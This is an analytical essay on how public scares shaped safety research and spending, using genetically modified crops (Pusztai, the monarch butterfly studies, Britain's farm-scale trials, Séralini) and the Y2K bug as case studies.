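Engineered food crops soon acquired a frightening nickname, "Frankenfood". In a letter published in *The New York Times* on 16 June 1992, Paul Lewis of Massachusetts wrote about the government's decision to exempt these crops from case-by-case review. He suggested that if companies wanted to sell "Frankenfood", it was perhaps time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". Word Spy, a website about new words, reproduces the letter, and the librarian Fred Shapiro (1999) dated its publication using a newspaper database. Lewis was joking, but his letter supported an article by Sheldon Krimsky, the critic of Asilomar, that questioned the exemption. By 1999 European protesters had taken up the word, usually without the argument about review.

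### Pusztai's potatoes

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, told the British television programme *World in Action* that genetically modified potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. He had not yet published the work. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that binds to sugars and can protect a plant from insects. According to The Independent, the institute suspended Pusztai, who had worked there for 37 years. An article archived by IATP, an American group that campaigns on farm policy, says the institute also confiscated his data and disbanded his research team.

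The Royal Society asked six independent reviewers to examine the data. Its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) lists serious faults. The modified potatoes contained almost 20 percent less protein than ordinary ones, so the researchers gave some rats extra protein in the longer experiment, which could itself have caused differences. The people taking measurements apparently knew what each rat had eaten. The researchers had also compared many diets using few animals, which makes chance differences likely. The Society found no convincing evidence of harm and said nobody should draw conclusions from the work.

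*The Lancet* published part of the research in October 1999, after its advisers had disagreed about it. Another article archived by IATP quotes the journal's editor, Richard Horton, as saying that publication was "not a vindication" of Pusztai's earlier claims. The Royal Society's president, Aaron Klug, objected that the experiment still lacked a group of rats on a low-protein diet without modified potatoes, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*.

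The scientific criticisms look right. But the Society had also said that only better experiments could clarify matters, and the institute had just broken up the team that might have done them. A European project later came close to such an experiment when it fed rats for 90 days on rice with the same snowdrop gene. Those rats drank more water and differed in several other ways, but the researchers considered none of the effects harmful. Campaigners still cite Pusztai as a scientist whose employer silenced him, though few people remember the rice study.

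### How the monarch studies turned a hazard into a risk

Bt maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The plant uses it to make a protein that kills the European corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into maize stalks. The EPA first approved the crop in 1995 without requiring tests on monarch butterflies. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Three Years Later*, the agency assumed that the protein could harm monarchs but thought they were unlikely to be in maize fields. It also expected Bt maize to make up about 5 percent of American field maize by 2000, but the share had already reached 26 percent by 1999.

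John Losey, an insect specialist at Cornell University, noticed how much milkweed, the only food monarch caterpillars eat, grew in and around these cornfields. He sprinkled corn pollen on milkweed leaves until they looked about as dusty as leaves he had seen outdoors, and put five caterpillars on each. After four days, 44 percent of the caterpillars given Bt pollen had died, and none of those given ordinary pollen had. *Nature* published his short paper on 20 May 1999. The *San Francisco Chronicle* ran the headline "Gene Spliced Corn Imperils Butterflies", and Greenpeace activists dressed as monarchs collapsed in front of the US Capitol.

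Losey had demonstrated a hazard, since the pollen could kill monarchs at some dose. To estimate the risk, researchers also needed to know how many caterpillars would eat that dose in a field. Losey had judged the amount of pollen by eye and never claimed to have measured exposure in the field.

An industry group made the first attempt to find out whether the crops endangered monarchs. It paid for field studies in the summer of 1999 and presented them at a public meeting in November. Before the scientists had finished speaking, a trade association issued a press release predicting that they would find no danger. A reporter from *The New York Times* asked the scientists whether they agreed, and some said they did not.

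The Agricultural Research Service, the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture, then took over coordination. It and the companies each contributed $100,000 in December 1999. Two months later, about 40 scientists from universities, government, industry and environmental groups met to decide what they needed to measure. The agency's *Researchers respond* adds that the steering committee overseeing the grants included people with concerns about biotechnology. The work led to six papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2001. Leff reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the EPA, which was deciding whether to renew its approvals, asked the journal to release the papers early so that the public could use them in its comments.

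The researchers counted pollen grains instead of judging the amount by eye. Milkweed leaves inside a maize field carried about 170 grains per square centimetre on average, compared with about 14 two metres outside the field. Pollen from the most widely planted types of Bt maize had no immediate effect on caterpillars even at more than 1,000 grains per square centimetre. One type, event 176, was much more toxic, but farmers grew it on less than 2 percent of the maize area and its makers did not seek to renew its approval. BioCentury's *Bt corn poses little risk to monarchs* reported that the other four products on the market had very little toxin in their pollen.

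These tests lasted only days, so Galen Dively of the University of Maryland and colleagues later kept caterpillars on milkweed naturally dusted with Bt pollen for as long as the maize shed it. About 24 percent fewer survived to adulthood than on milkweed with ordinary pollen. But a caterpillar is at risk only if it lives in a maize-growing region and feeds in or beside a Bt maize field while pollen is falling. Dively's group estimated that this was true of about 2.4 percent of the breeding population. Multiplying 0.24 by 0.024 gives about 0.006, so Bt pollen would kill roughly six monarchs in every thousand.

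Some uncertainty remains about how much pollen caterpillars eat. *Accumulation and variability of maize pollen deposition on leaves* reports much higher and more uneven deposits on European plants than regulators had assumed. A young caterpillar eats only a small part of one leaf, so its dose may be far from the average for the whole leaf. Still, regulators now have a method they can update with such findings. According to *EFSA is working to advance the environmental risk assessment*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has since 2009 combined a curve relating pollen dose to deaths with measurements of how pollen thins out with distance from a field.

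Some research would probably have followed even without the headlines. Two scientists in Iowa had already reported results similar to Losey's at a meeting in March 1999. Companies passed their abstract to the EPA, as the law required, and the agency soon began discussing further research with them. Margaret Mellon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that publicised Losey's paper, nevertheless believed that "without media attention we knew nothing would be done". The publicity likely made the research faster and larger, and after the November meeting it gave officials a reason to involve people whom critics would trust. The research was also cheap, at a little over $200,000 in grants.

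### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

Britain ran much larger trials on a different question, whether spraying herbicide-tolerant crops would harm farmland wildlife. Companies had engineered beet, maize and oilseed rape to survive a herbicide that kills nearly all other plants, so farmers could spray while the crop was growing. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried that fields with fewer weeds would leave insects and birds with less to eat. The industry agreed to postpone commercial planting while the government investigated.

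For the Farm Scale Evaluations, researchers split each field in two, using around 60 fields per crop. The farmer grew the engineered crop with its herbicide on one half and an ordinary variety with the usual weedkillers on the other. Both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, so differences between them were easier to trace to the crop and its spraying. The researchers had calculated that about 60 fields would usually be enough to detect a 50 percent difference in the abundance of a plant or animal. The programme cost about £6 million.

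The results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003. At the end of the season, weeds in the engineered beet weighed about a sixth as much as those in ordinary beet. In spring rape, they weighed about a third as much. The engineered halves of both crops also had fewer butterflies, and the engineered beet had fewer bees. But in maize, the engineered half had about 80 percent more weeds and more of several kinds of insect. A study of winter rape, published in 2005, found fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies with the engineered crop, but more grasses.

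Part of genetically modified maize's advantage came from a poor comparison. Most farmers had treated their ordinary maize with atrazine or related weedkillers, which are very thorough and which the European Union was about to withdraw. A later analysis found that without these weedkillers, the advantage would shrink but probably not disappear.

The trials succeeded as safety research because they tested a specific expert concern and found an effect large enough to matter. But the herbicide caused that effect, and a conventionally bred plant that tolerated the same spray could have had the same effect, so the results did little to support the fear of "Frankenfood". The government approved the maize with conditions in March 2004. Bayer, which owned it, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic, and nobody grew the beet or rape commercially in Britain.

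Public alarm probably influenced the programme's scale more than its design. The question came from English Nature, but the government decided to spend millions on it during the uproar that followed Pusztai's broadcast. Opponents then attacked the experiment meant to test their claims. According to a 1999 article archived by IATP, one early farm-scale site was lost when the landowner ordered the farmer to remove the crop, and activists destroyed another in Oxfordshire. Jack Cunningham, the minister responsible, said that Britain might have to stop publishing the locations of trials, as Germany had done. Researchers still had enough fields to complete the study.

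### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen and colleagues published a two-year rat study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. It tested NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, and Roundup itself. The paper reported more tumours and earlier deaths, and included photographs of rats with large growths. Some journalists got early access by agreeing not to consult other scientists, so the first articles contained little criticism.

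The study used 200 rats in groups of ten, with nine treated groups and only one untreated group for each sex. Two of the ten untreated females died before reaching the average lifespan, compared with seven of ten in the treated group with the most early deaths. If the diet made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7 times in 100, and this was the most striking of nine comparisons. Séralini's group also chose a strain of rat that often develops tumours in old age, which makes a real effect hard to see with so few animals.

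EFSA and several national agencies rejected the conclusions. In November 2013 the journal retracted the paper against Séralini's wishes. The journal's editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Critics of the retraction said that journals do not usually retract papers for being inconclusive, and another journal republished the study in 2014.

Governments had acted by then. Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food in November 2012, partly because of the study, and its cabinet did not lift the ban until 2022. The European Commission paid about €3 million for a project called G-TwYST to test the same maize properly. Its two-year cancer study used a different strain of rat, with 50 of each sex per group. A French project, GMO90+, fed rats NK603 or another modified maize for six months and looked for early signs of disease. Neither project found that the maize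 caused harm.

A third European project, GRACE, began in June 2012, three months before Séralini's paper, so it was not a response to the paper, though people sometimes count it as one. Its researchers examined whether routine feeding trials are useful and concluded that a 90-day trial adds little unless other tests have given reason to suspect a problem. The Commission had made such trials compulsory for most new modified crops in 2013, and it kept the rule after the GRACE results were reported.

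### What governments spent

Public spending on these risks began long before the scares of the late 1990s. The European Commission reported in 2010 that the EU had spent over €300 million since 1982 on more than 130 projects on the safety of genetically modified organisms. Fifty of these projects, costing €200 million, dated from 2001 to 2010. The totals include modified microbes and animals, so the share for crops alone is smaller. By 2001 the Commission had counted only about €70 million over the previous fifteen years. Annual spending therefore rose about fourfold after the European controversy, though EU research budgets also grew overall during that period.

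The United States took a steadier approach. A 1990 law required the Department of Agriculture to set aside at least 1 percent of its spending on biotechnology research for risk assessment, and Congress raised this to 2 percent in 2002. The 1990 law came after the fights over ice-minus bacteria but before the word "Frankenfood" was coined. The grants have usually come to a few million dollars a year. Companies have probably spent much more on safety tests, but no comparable total exists for them.

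### The price of reporting a possible harm

Even with more money, this was not a comfortable field to work in. In October 2007 Emma Rosi-Marshall, a stream ecologist at Loyola University Chicago, published a study of what happens when Bt maize washes into streams. She and her colleagues found maize leaves, cobs and pollen in twelve Indiana streams. In the laboratory, caddis fly larvae, which live in streams, grew half as fast on Bt debris as on debris from ordinary maize. *GM crops* (Waltz 2009), a report for *Nature*, describes what followed.

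Within two weeks, other scientists had sent strong objections to the authors, the journal and the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work. The eleven signatories of one letter called the experimental design "sloppy" and asked how much scarce money scientists would have to divert "to calm this new scare". Monsanto sent the EPA a six-page critique. Two commentators, Henry Miller and Klaus Ammann, wrote that the paper's use of evidence "arguably amounts to investigator misconduct". Ammann later told Waltz that he had a "bad feeling" about the accusation. Rosi-Marshall had finished her doctorate only a few years earlier and had no permanent post.

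Some of the objections were fair. The paper's abstract referred to "unexpected ecosystem-scale consequences", which a laboratory test could not show, and the authors admitted that the wording was a mistake. Critics also wanted a comparison between maize plants that differed only in the Bt gene. The authors replied that such plants would have differed in nutritional value, so they had matched the food for nutrients instead. Scientists not involved in the dispute generally thought the results were preliminary but worth having. One of them, Arthur Benke, noticed that none of the critics had asked for further studies of the insects.

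Few of the critics seem to have acted for money. Most believed that the crops were safe and useful, and that regulators had treated the crops unfairly. They also remembered that Losey's monarch paper had given activists years of material, and did not want another preliminary result to do the same. As in Vicki Colvin's case, they directed their anger at a specialist with data rather than at the people who had written about Frankenstein.

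The critics' fear had some basis. In January 2008 a French advisory body cited Rosi-Marshall's paper, among other evidence, in finding that a Monsanto maize called MON810 might affect wildlife. Two days later France announced a ban on growing it. The critics' letters had not prevented this, although one critic, Wayne Parrott, believed that the effect on policy would have been "much worse" without them.

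It is harder to tell whether the attacks drove people out of the field. Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at Berkeley, told Waltz that young scientists had often told him they were avoiding the subject because of what they saw. Chapela was not a neutral source, since he had faced fierce criticism for a 2001 paper on modified genes in Mexican maize, and nobody seems to have counted how many stayed away. Losey's experience was better. He told the seed companies about his paper before it appeared, turned down an offer to join their research, and later co-authored one of the six monarch papers.

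Vandalism also made field trials more expensive. In 2012 Rothamsted Research in England began a field trial of wheat it had engineered to repel aphids. The research cost about £730,000 and the security about £2.2 million. A small university group studying risk could not have paid for that security.

### Did reassuring results change minds or laws?

Opinion surveys suggest that the studies changed few minds. In European Union surveys, the share of people who said they worried about genetically modified organisms in food went from 62 percent in 2005 to 66 percent in 2010, although the results of the British trials and the monarch studies had been published by then and EU projects had produced years of largely reassuring results. In the United States, a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015 found that 88 percent of scientists thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared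 with 37 percent of the public.

One explanation is that people never heard about the later studies. *The New York Times* may report on its front page that butterflies are dying, but newspapers seldom report that they survived. *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology* (Priest, 2009) offers two other explanations. Knowing more about a technology is only very weakly correlated with approving of it, because people also judge it by their values and by whether they trust its promoters. News coverage of modified crops also often presented "dueling scientists", which polarised opinion. If so, every new study gave each side another expert to quote. The loss of trust was serious enough for the Royal Society to adopt a more open approach to nanotechnology, according to The Independent's *Scientists support Prince on nanotech*.

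European policy mostly followed opinion. The EU approved MON810 for cultivation in April 1998 (Montenegro, *Scientific Flip-Flop*, 2009). In 2015 it allowed member states to ban modified crops without having to show any danger to health or the environment, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. The approval process remained slow. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) puts the cost of developing a modified crop for the European market at several tens of millions of euros, which in practice restricts development to large multinational companies, the kind many campaigners had objected to.

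The EU changed its law in 2026, but for a different kind of plant. Gene editing can alter a few letters of a plant's own DNA, or add a gene from a species that breeders could cross with it, without adding DNA from an unrelated organism. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made by newer methods of this kind. The EU adopted separate rules for them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, these entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Category 1 plants, whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, will be exempt from the older law once officials have verified that they qualify. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, will stay under the older law with some adjustments.

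Opponents were not reassured. A statement published as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders".

The reasons given in the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) suggest that safety research influenced some of the rules but not others. Legislators cited existing evidence on the safety of edited plants as a reason to relax the rules. But despite decades of feeding trials on crops with genes from unrelated species, such as Bt maize, they kept those crops under the old law and wrote that there was "no indication" that its requirements for them needed changing.

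Legislators also excluded two traits from category 1, however small the edit. One is herbicide tolerance, because it can lead to heavier spraying and resistant weeds. The other is production of a known insecticide, because it may harm pollinators and other useful insects. The first concern is close to the one British researchers had tested in split fields, and the second to the one Losey had raised with milkweed leaves. The regulation does not cite either study as a reason, so their influence is uncertain, but the distinction fits the research, in which the effects on wildlife came from what a crop did to weeds and insects rather than from genetic modification itself.

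### Useful science or wasted money?

People who defend the alarms can point to real gaps in knowledge. The EPA had approved a crop that kills caterpillars without testing it on monarch butterflies, and had greatly underestimated how fast farmers would plant it. Before the Farm Scale Evaluations, nobody knew how much the new herbicides would reduce the weeds and seeds that farmland animals eat. Companies had little reason to pay for research on either question. The monarch research cost a few hundred thousand dollars and the Farm Scale Evaluations cost £6 million, both small sums compared with the value of the crops, and the methods remained useful afterwards.

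The trials that followed Séralini's study are the best example for those who think the money was wasted. His design could not have shown what he claimed, and regulators already had evidence that NK603 was safe to eat. Repeating the experiment properly made them more confident in a conclusion they had already reached. The same millions could have gone to questions that were still open, such as the effect of Bt debris on streams. The new trials also seemed unlikely to change minds, since people who distrusted the first set of official experts had little reason to trust the second.

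The difference lies mainly in what the research had to find out. Losey and English Nature had each described a way harm might occur, and researchers could measure each step. Séralini's paper showed pictures of tumours but gave no well-supported mechanism. Public alarm led to research funding in all these cases alike. The accompanying polarisation did the most harm to scientists like Rosi-Marshall, who had asked good questions but needed a second experiment to follow up their first answers.

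## The Y2K bug: repairs that were funded and then remembered as a hoax

The Y2K bug, a fault in the way computers stored the year, was expected to cause failures on a known date, 1 January 2000, whereas no single day will settle the argument over modified crops. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs beforehand, and very little went wrong. Less than a week later, as Rankin noted in *Rankin On Thursday* (2000), some people were already saying that the bug had never existed and that computer consultants had invented it to make money.

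Safety work on Y2K was mostly engineering and testing, because programmers already understood the fault and had to find every instance, correct it and check the result. Y2K is therefore a good test of whether alarm brings money for prevention, but a poor test of whether it helps research, because there was barely a research field. Mueller's *Y2k "Seven Months After"* finds that scientists made no comprehensive investigation of the problem before or after 1 January 2000.

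### How two missing digits cause errors

Early programmers wrote 1969 as 69 to save space. According to the New York Review of Books, computer memory cost roughly a million times as much in 1960 as it did near the end of the century. Most programmers also assumed that someone would replace their software long before 2000.

Suppose a payroll program works out a child's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, using only the last two digits of each. For a child born in 1995, it correctly calculates 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 95 = −95, and if it ignores the minus sign, it gets an age of 95. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that this error kept parents at a Berlin opera house from receiving a family subsidy. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K services. He also mentions a video shop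 in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years.

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits, but this meant changing every program and file that used the date, including those of other companies that exchanged data. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept the stored data and added a rule for reading it. A program might treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It would then calculate the child's age in 2000 as 2000 − 1995 = 5.

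Windowing can make organisations disagree about dates. If one company's window ends at 19 and its supplier's ends at 49, the company will read the year 25 as 1925 and the supplier will read it as 2025. Windows also expire, and the one ending at 19 began giving wrong answers in 2020. Some organisations only set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Many others replaced their old systems.

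Finding the fault often took longer than correcting it. The food company Kraft had to test 832 of the small computers that control factory machinery to find about three with a problem. Only about 83 of them used dates at all. When the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks in one of its plants to 31 December 1999, the security system shut down and no one could get in or out.

### From a trade magazine to the end of the world

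A few people noticed the fault early but couldn't get anyone to act. Time reports that in 1977 Peter de Jager, a young computer operator at IBM, entered 77 for the year when typing the date into a banking system. He told his manager that the machine would not work in 2000, and the manager laughed.

De Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" appeared in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in September 1993 (Best, *The Y2K Computer Bug*, 1999). It compared the industry to a driver who can see a crash coming and cannot stop. Apart from its title and that comparison, the article was close to an expert concern, because De Jager was writing for people who ran computers about a fault they could check for themselves. He warned them of billions of dollars in programming costs and a loss of public confidence in their profession.

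By January 1997, de Jager was writing for general readers. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997), he asked them to imagine that all computer programs went on strike, leaving no air traffic, no traffic lights and no goods in the shops. The article said that this would happen only if nobody fixed the programs. But many programs made no important use of dates, so the claim went well beyond the evidence. A conference on the year 2000 problem sponsored the page.

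The press and politicians also gave warnings. *A millennium meltdown?* (Mungo, 1997), published in the *Independent* that September, described grounded planes, closed schools and refused credit cards. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired a Senate committee on the subject, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a devastating worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Others predicted "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase common enough to be abbreviated to TEOTWAWKI. Some people stored tinned food and bottled water.

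The most frightening stories were about embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations. These chips were harder to correct than a company's payroll software because they were built into machines. If many failed at once, one breakdown might cause another until the electricity went off.

### Which came first, the budgets or the panic?

Some large organisations started work before de Jager's article appeared. According to a December 1996 briefing for British members of parliament, quoted by Thomas, the New York Stock Exchange had finished its repairs after seven years and $30 million. It must therefore have begun around 1989.

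Senior managers elsewhere were slower. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70 percent of information technology managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with only 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit. Most of the specialists already knew about the fault but needed someone to persuade the people who controlled the money.

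Auditors did much of this persuading. By 1997 most British audit firms had told their clients to get their essential systems certified, because otherwise the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts. Early failures helped too, since systems that processed future dates would run into the problem before 2000. About a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, and in January 1997 the company was preparing to fine banks that had not dealt with these machines.

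The Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) gives the US government's Y2K spending by fiscal year. Each fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, and the last two figures are estimates from June 1999.

| Fiscal year | Federal Y2K spending, millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65.1 | 1% |
| 1997 | 815.5 | 10% |
| 1998 | 2,627.5 | 33% |
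| 1999 | 3,909.7 | 49% |
| 2000 | 632.1 | 8% |

By the time Mungo's article appeared, federal agencies had spent about $880 million. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), Congress held its first Y2K hearing in April 1996, and GAO put the problem on its high-risk list in February 1997. Funding therefore began before the popular panic of 1998 and 1999, but most of the money came during it, including $3.35 billion that Congress set aside as emergency funding for fiscal 1999.

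That overlap does not mean that the panic caused the later spending, because the deadline would have pushed the most expensive work, rewriting and testing large systems, into 1998 and 1999 anyway. But public fear probably contributed to the creation of the emergency fund. The Department of Defense spent part of its share replacing components in equipment it did not class as mission-critical, such as heating and building security systems.

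Private spending is harder to date. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects estimates of total American spending, which range from $100 billion to $225 billion. One of them, from the research firm International Data Corporation, is $134 billion. The same firm put American spending in 1999 alone at $34 billion. If the two figures are comparable, about three-quarters of the money was spent before 1999, the year the panic peaked.

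Expert concern, auditors and early failures therefore seem to have started the repairs. Popular alarm may have expanded the repairs, and may have reached small firms that had no auditor. Thomas thinks people exaggerated the threat partly because they needed to get attention for it. He says companies selling equipment and advice, people looking for headlines, and religious and survivalist groups also exaggerated it.

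### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Thomas argues that the danger was real and that the repairs removed most of it. For example, engineers found a date fault in the field equipment for Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile that would have stopped the missile from firing. BP told Thomas's consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified the whole programme, because the error would have caused so much disruption.

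Some faults remained after the repairs. The worst that Thomas describes was in PathLAN, a laboratory system that nine British hospitals used to help estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the women's ages. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the syndrome.

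Thomas's long list of failures should be read with some caution, because he took many of them from websites that collected such stories. The list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, but the news page that reported them has disappeared. The Senate committee lists only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants. Thomas also made his living from these repairs for several years, although the work gave him unusually good access to what engineers found.

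The Australian economist John Quiggin was sceptical both before and after the date. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and used "fix on failure" for the rest, correcting faults when they appeared, as with any other software.

His strongest evidence comes from people who prepared little and still had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong there, or at the many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that had not prepared. Umpleby (2001), who lists Italy among the puzzles, writes that people who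 had followed the subject were surprised.

Quiggin also points out that the failures should have started in 1999, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year then and some were badly prepared. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of all failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. In September 1999, Quiggin wrote that the best forecast for 2000 was no critical failures, since nobody had reported one so far that year.

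### Did Italy benefit from other people's repairs?

Defenders of the spending reply that those who prepared also protected those who did not. An article in The Conversation makes this argument, noting that software companies sent corrected versions to customers worldwide. A small firm that installed a routine update might have fixed its date problem without knowing it had one.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up with United Nations backing. The price of repairs fell to a few cents per line of code because companies developed tools that found and corrected dates automatically. In 1996 experts had expected repairs to cost $1 or $2 per line, and more than $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Early starters had also tested power stations, telephone systems and lifts, and learned that serious faults occurred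 in only a few kinds of equipment, so late starters could go straight to those.

IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. The Center divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computers, and got $97 a line for Italy and about $195 for the United States. Sweden had the highest figure, $318, which weakens Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries responded on a large scale.

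But these figures cover only 1999, when the United States had already done most of its work. Dividing IDC's American total of $134 billion by the same 172 million lines gives nearly $780 a line. If Italy had spent very little before 1999, the real gap was closer to eightfold than twofold. Cheaper tools and Italy's lighter dependence on computers could explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

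Quiggin gives two answers to the claim that Italy benefited from other countries' work. First, if safety had required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have borrowed the results. Second, if borrowing did work, Australia should have done it too. The first answer works against the more extreme warnings about embedded chips but is weaker for ordinary software, where one supplier's correction can serve thousands of customers. In the second, he ignores that someone had to pay for the tools and tests before anyone could borrow them. Waiting would also have looked reckless in 1996, when experts expected prices to rise.

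By 1999, it made much more sense to wait for a system to fail before repairing it, at least if the failure wouldn't hurt anyone. But that was the year the US government spent the most on repairs, and the year the panic peaked. The extra money spent at the end because of the alarm therefore probably paid for the least useful repairs.

Systems that nobody had repaired provide a more direct test. Some shops did not install a free upgrade to their credit card software, and the software charged their customers more than once for the same purchase. By mid-February 2000, 872 hospitals, doctors and other health providers had sent Medicare, the American health programme for older people, at least 50,475 claims with dates in 1900 or 2099. Most of these claims came from providers that had not upgraded. The fault was evidently real, but leaving it unrepaired usually caused minor problems that people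 could fix within days.

PathLAN shows the limits of fixing systems only after they fail. Quiggin would have made exceptions for critical systems that must run continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation, but a laboratory program that calculates a woman's age would not obviously have qualified. PathLAN also kept producing plausible numbers, so nobody knew it needed fixing.

The fear of a general collapse has much less support. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. The Center adds that when a chip did "fail", it often only recorded the wrong date while the machine kept running. Repairs cannot explain the lower estimate, because it came from testing the chips.

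### The preparedness paradox

When preparation keeps the harm from a danger small, people tend to conclude that the danger was never real. This is called the preparedness paradox, and Y2K is a standard example. The paradox does not prove that the Y2K repairs were necessary, because New Year would also have been quiet if the danger had been exaggerated.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose you start out thinking the danger was equally likely to be serious or slight. In a well-prepared country, the chance of a quiet New Year was 95 percent if the danger was slight and, because of the repairs, 90 percent if it was serious. A quiet New Year then raises the probability that the danger was slight from 50 percent to only 51 percent, because the night was almost as likely to be quiet if the danger was serious.

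A country that did little provides better evidence of how serious the danger was. If a serious danger would have given it only a 20 percent chance of a quiet night, then a quiet night raises the probability that the danger was slight to 83 percent. But if corrected software from abroad had raised that chance to 60 percent, the probability that the danger was slight is only 61 percent. The argument about Italy therefore matters more than what happened in America.

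Governments could have collected much better evidence by comparing repaired and unrepaired systems of the same kind, but they had little interest in doing so. Quiggin complains that Australia's report on an estimated A$12 billion of spending was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis. Companies and governments also had reason to keep quiet about failures. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the Center's website, although reliable news services had reported some in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Bennett as saying that many people abroad were simply embarrassed.

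Backus, Schwein and colleagues (2001), in *Comparing expectations to actual events*, review a computer model they built in mid-1998 to predict how Y2K would affect a single technology company. The model recommended responses that required information to move through the company faster than it could, and by then it was too late to do much. Because the study covers only one company, it cannot tell us how dangerous the bug was elsewhere.

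Quiggin's explanation for the overspending fits the evidence better than a conspiracy of consultants does. Managers who approved unnecessary repairs ran almost no risk, since a quiet New Year would look like success, while those who refused repairs could expect blame and perhaps a lawsuit if their systems failed. Consultants took advantage of these incentives but did not need to create them.

### What remained after January 2000

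The attention hypothesis predicts that alarm leaves lasting organisations behind, but Y2K mostly did not. The Senate committee closed on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which had coordinated the American effort, lasted until the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Officials had set up these bodies to meet a deadline, and the bodies had nothing to do once it had passed.

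While making the repairs, many organisations drew up a complete list of their computer systems for the first time, and the Department of Defense learned how many critical ones it had. Companies replaced old equipment and found out which suppliers they depended on. Several official reports and Thomas agree on these benefits, though all these accounts come from people who had worked on the repairs or supervised them.

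Officials hoped that the same partnerships would help protect power, banking and communications from computer attacks, and in September 2000 GAO urged the government not to lose the momentum. But the effort to protect such infrastructure did not begin with Y2K. Congress had raised the subject in 1996 and 1997, and President Clinton signed a directive on it in May 1998. Thomas thinks that little changed in the long run, and that companies still put cost and speed ahead of security when they write software.

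Some people also credit Y2K planning with helping businesses recover from the attacks of September 2001. This is plausible, since federal agencies had to submit plans in June 1999 for continuing their work if systems failed, and many companies wrote similar ones. But the plans are not evidence that anyone used them two years later, and without records from the affected firms, the claim is anecdotal.

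The next big date fault is due in 2038. Many systems based on Unix, a widely used family of operating systems, count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and store the total in 32 binary digits. One digit shows whether the number is positive or negative, and the other 31 can hold at most 2,147,483,647 seconds. The count will reach that limit on 19 January 2038. One second later, the clock on an uncorrected system will jump back to December 1901. Storing the total in 64 binary digits solves the problem for billions of years.

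The Senate committee wrote in 2000 that the "sensationalism" around Y2K had made people more aware of such dates, so programmers were less likely to be surprised by them. This is unusually direct official praise for a scare, but it was a prediction. The Conversation agrees that Unix programmers know about the fault. In a comment on Quiggin's twenty-fifth anniversary essay, *Y2K*, a reader who programs embedded systems describes already converting them. This evidence doesn't show how much of the work is due to Y2K, since any competent programmer could discover the limit without it.

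Quiggin (2009) says in *An echo of Y2K* that the hoax story became a staple of climate sceptics' rhetoric, starting with a commentary from the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, on 15 January 2000. Thomas also complains that people use Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, and The Conversation says opponents of vaccination do the same. People clearly make the argument, but documented cases of an official citing Y2K to refuse money for a later danger are hard to find. Quiggin noticed that most of the climate sceptics had gone along with the Y2K spending until the new year and raised doubts only afterwards. They already rejected the climate warnings, so Y2K probably gave them a convenient example more than it changed their minds.

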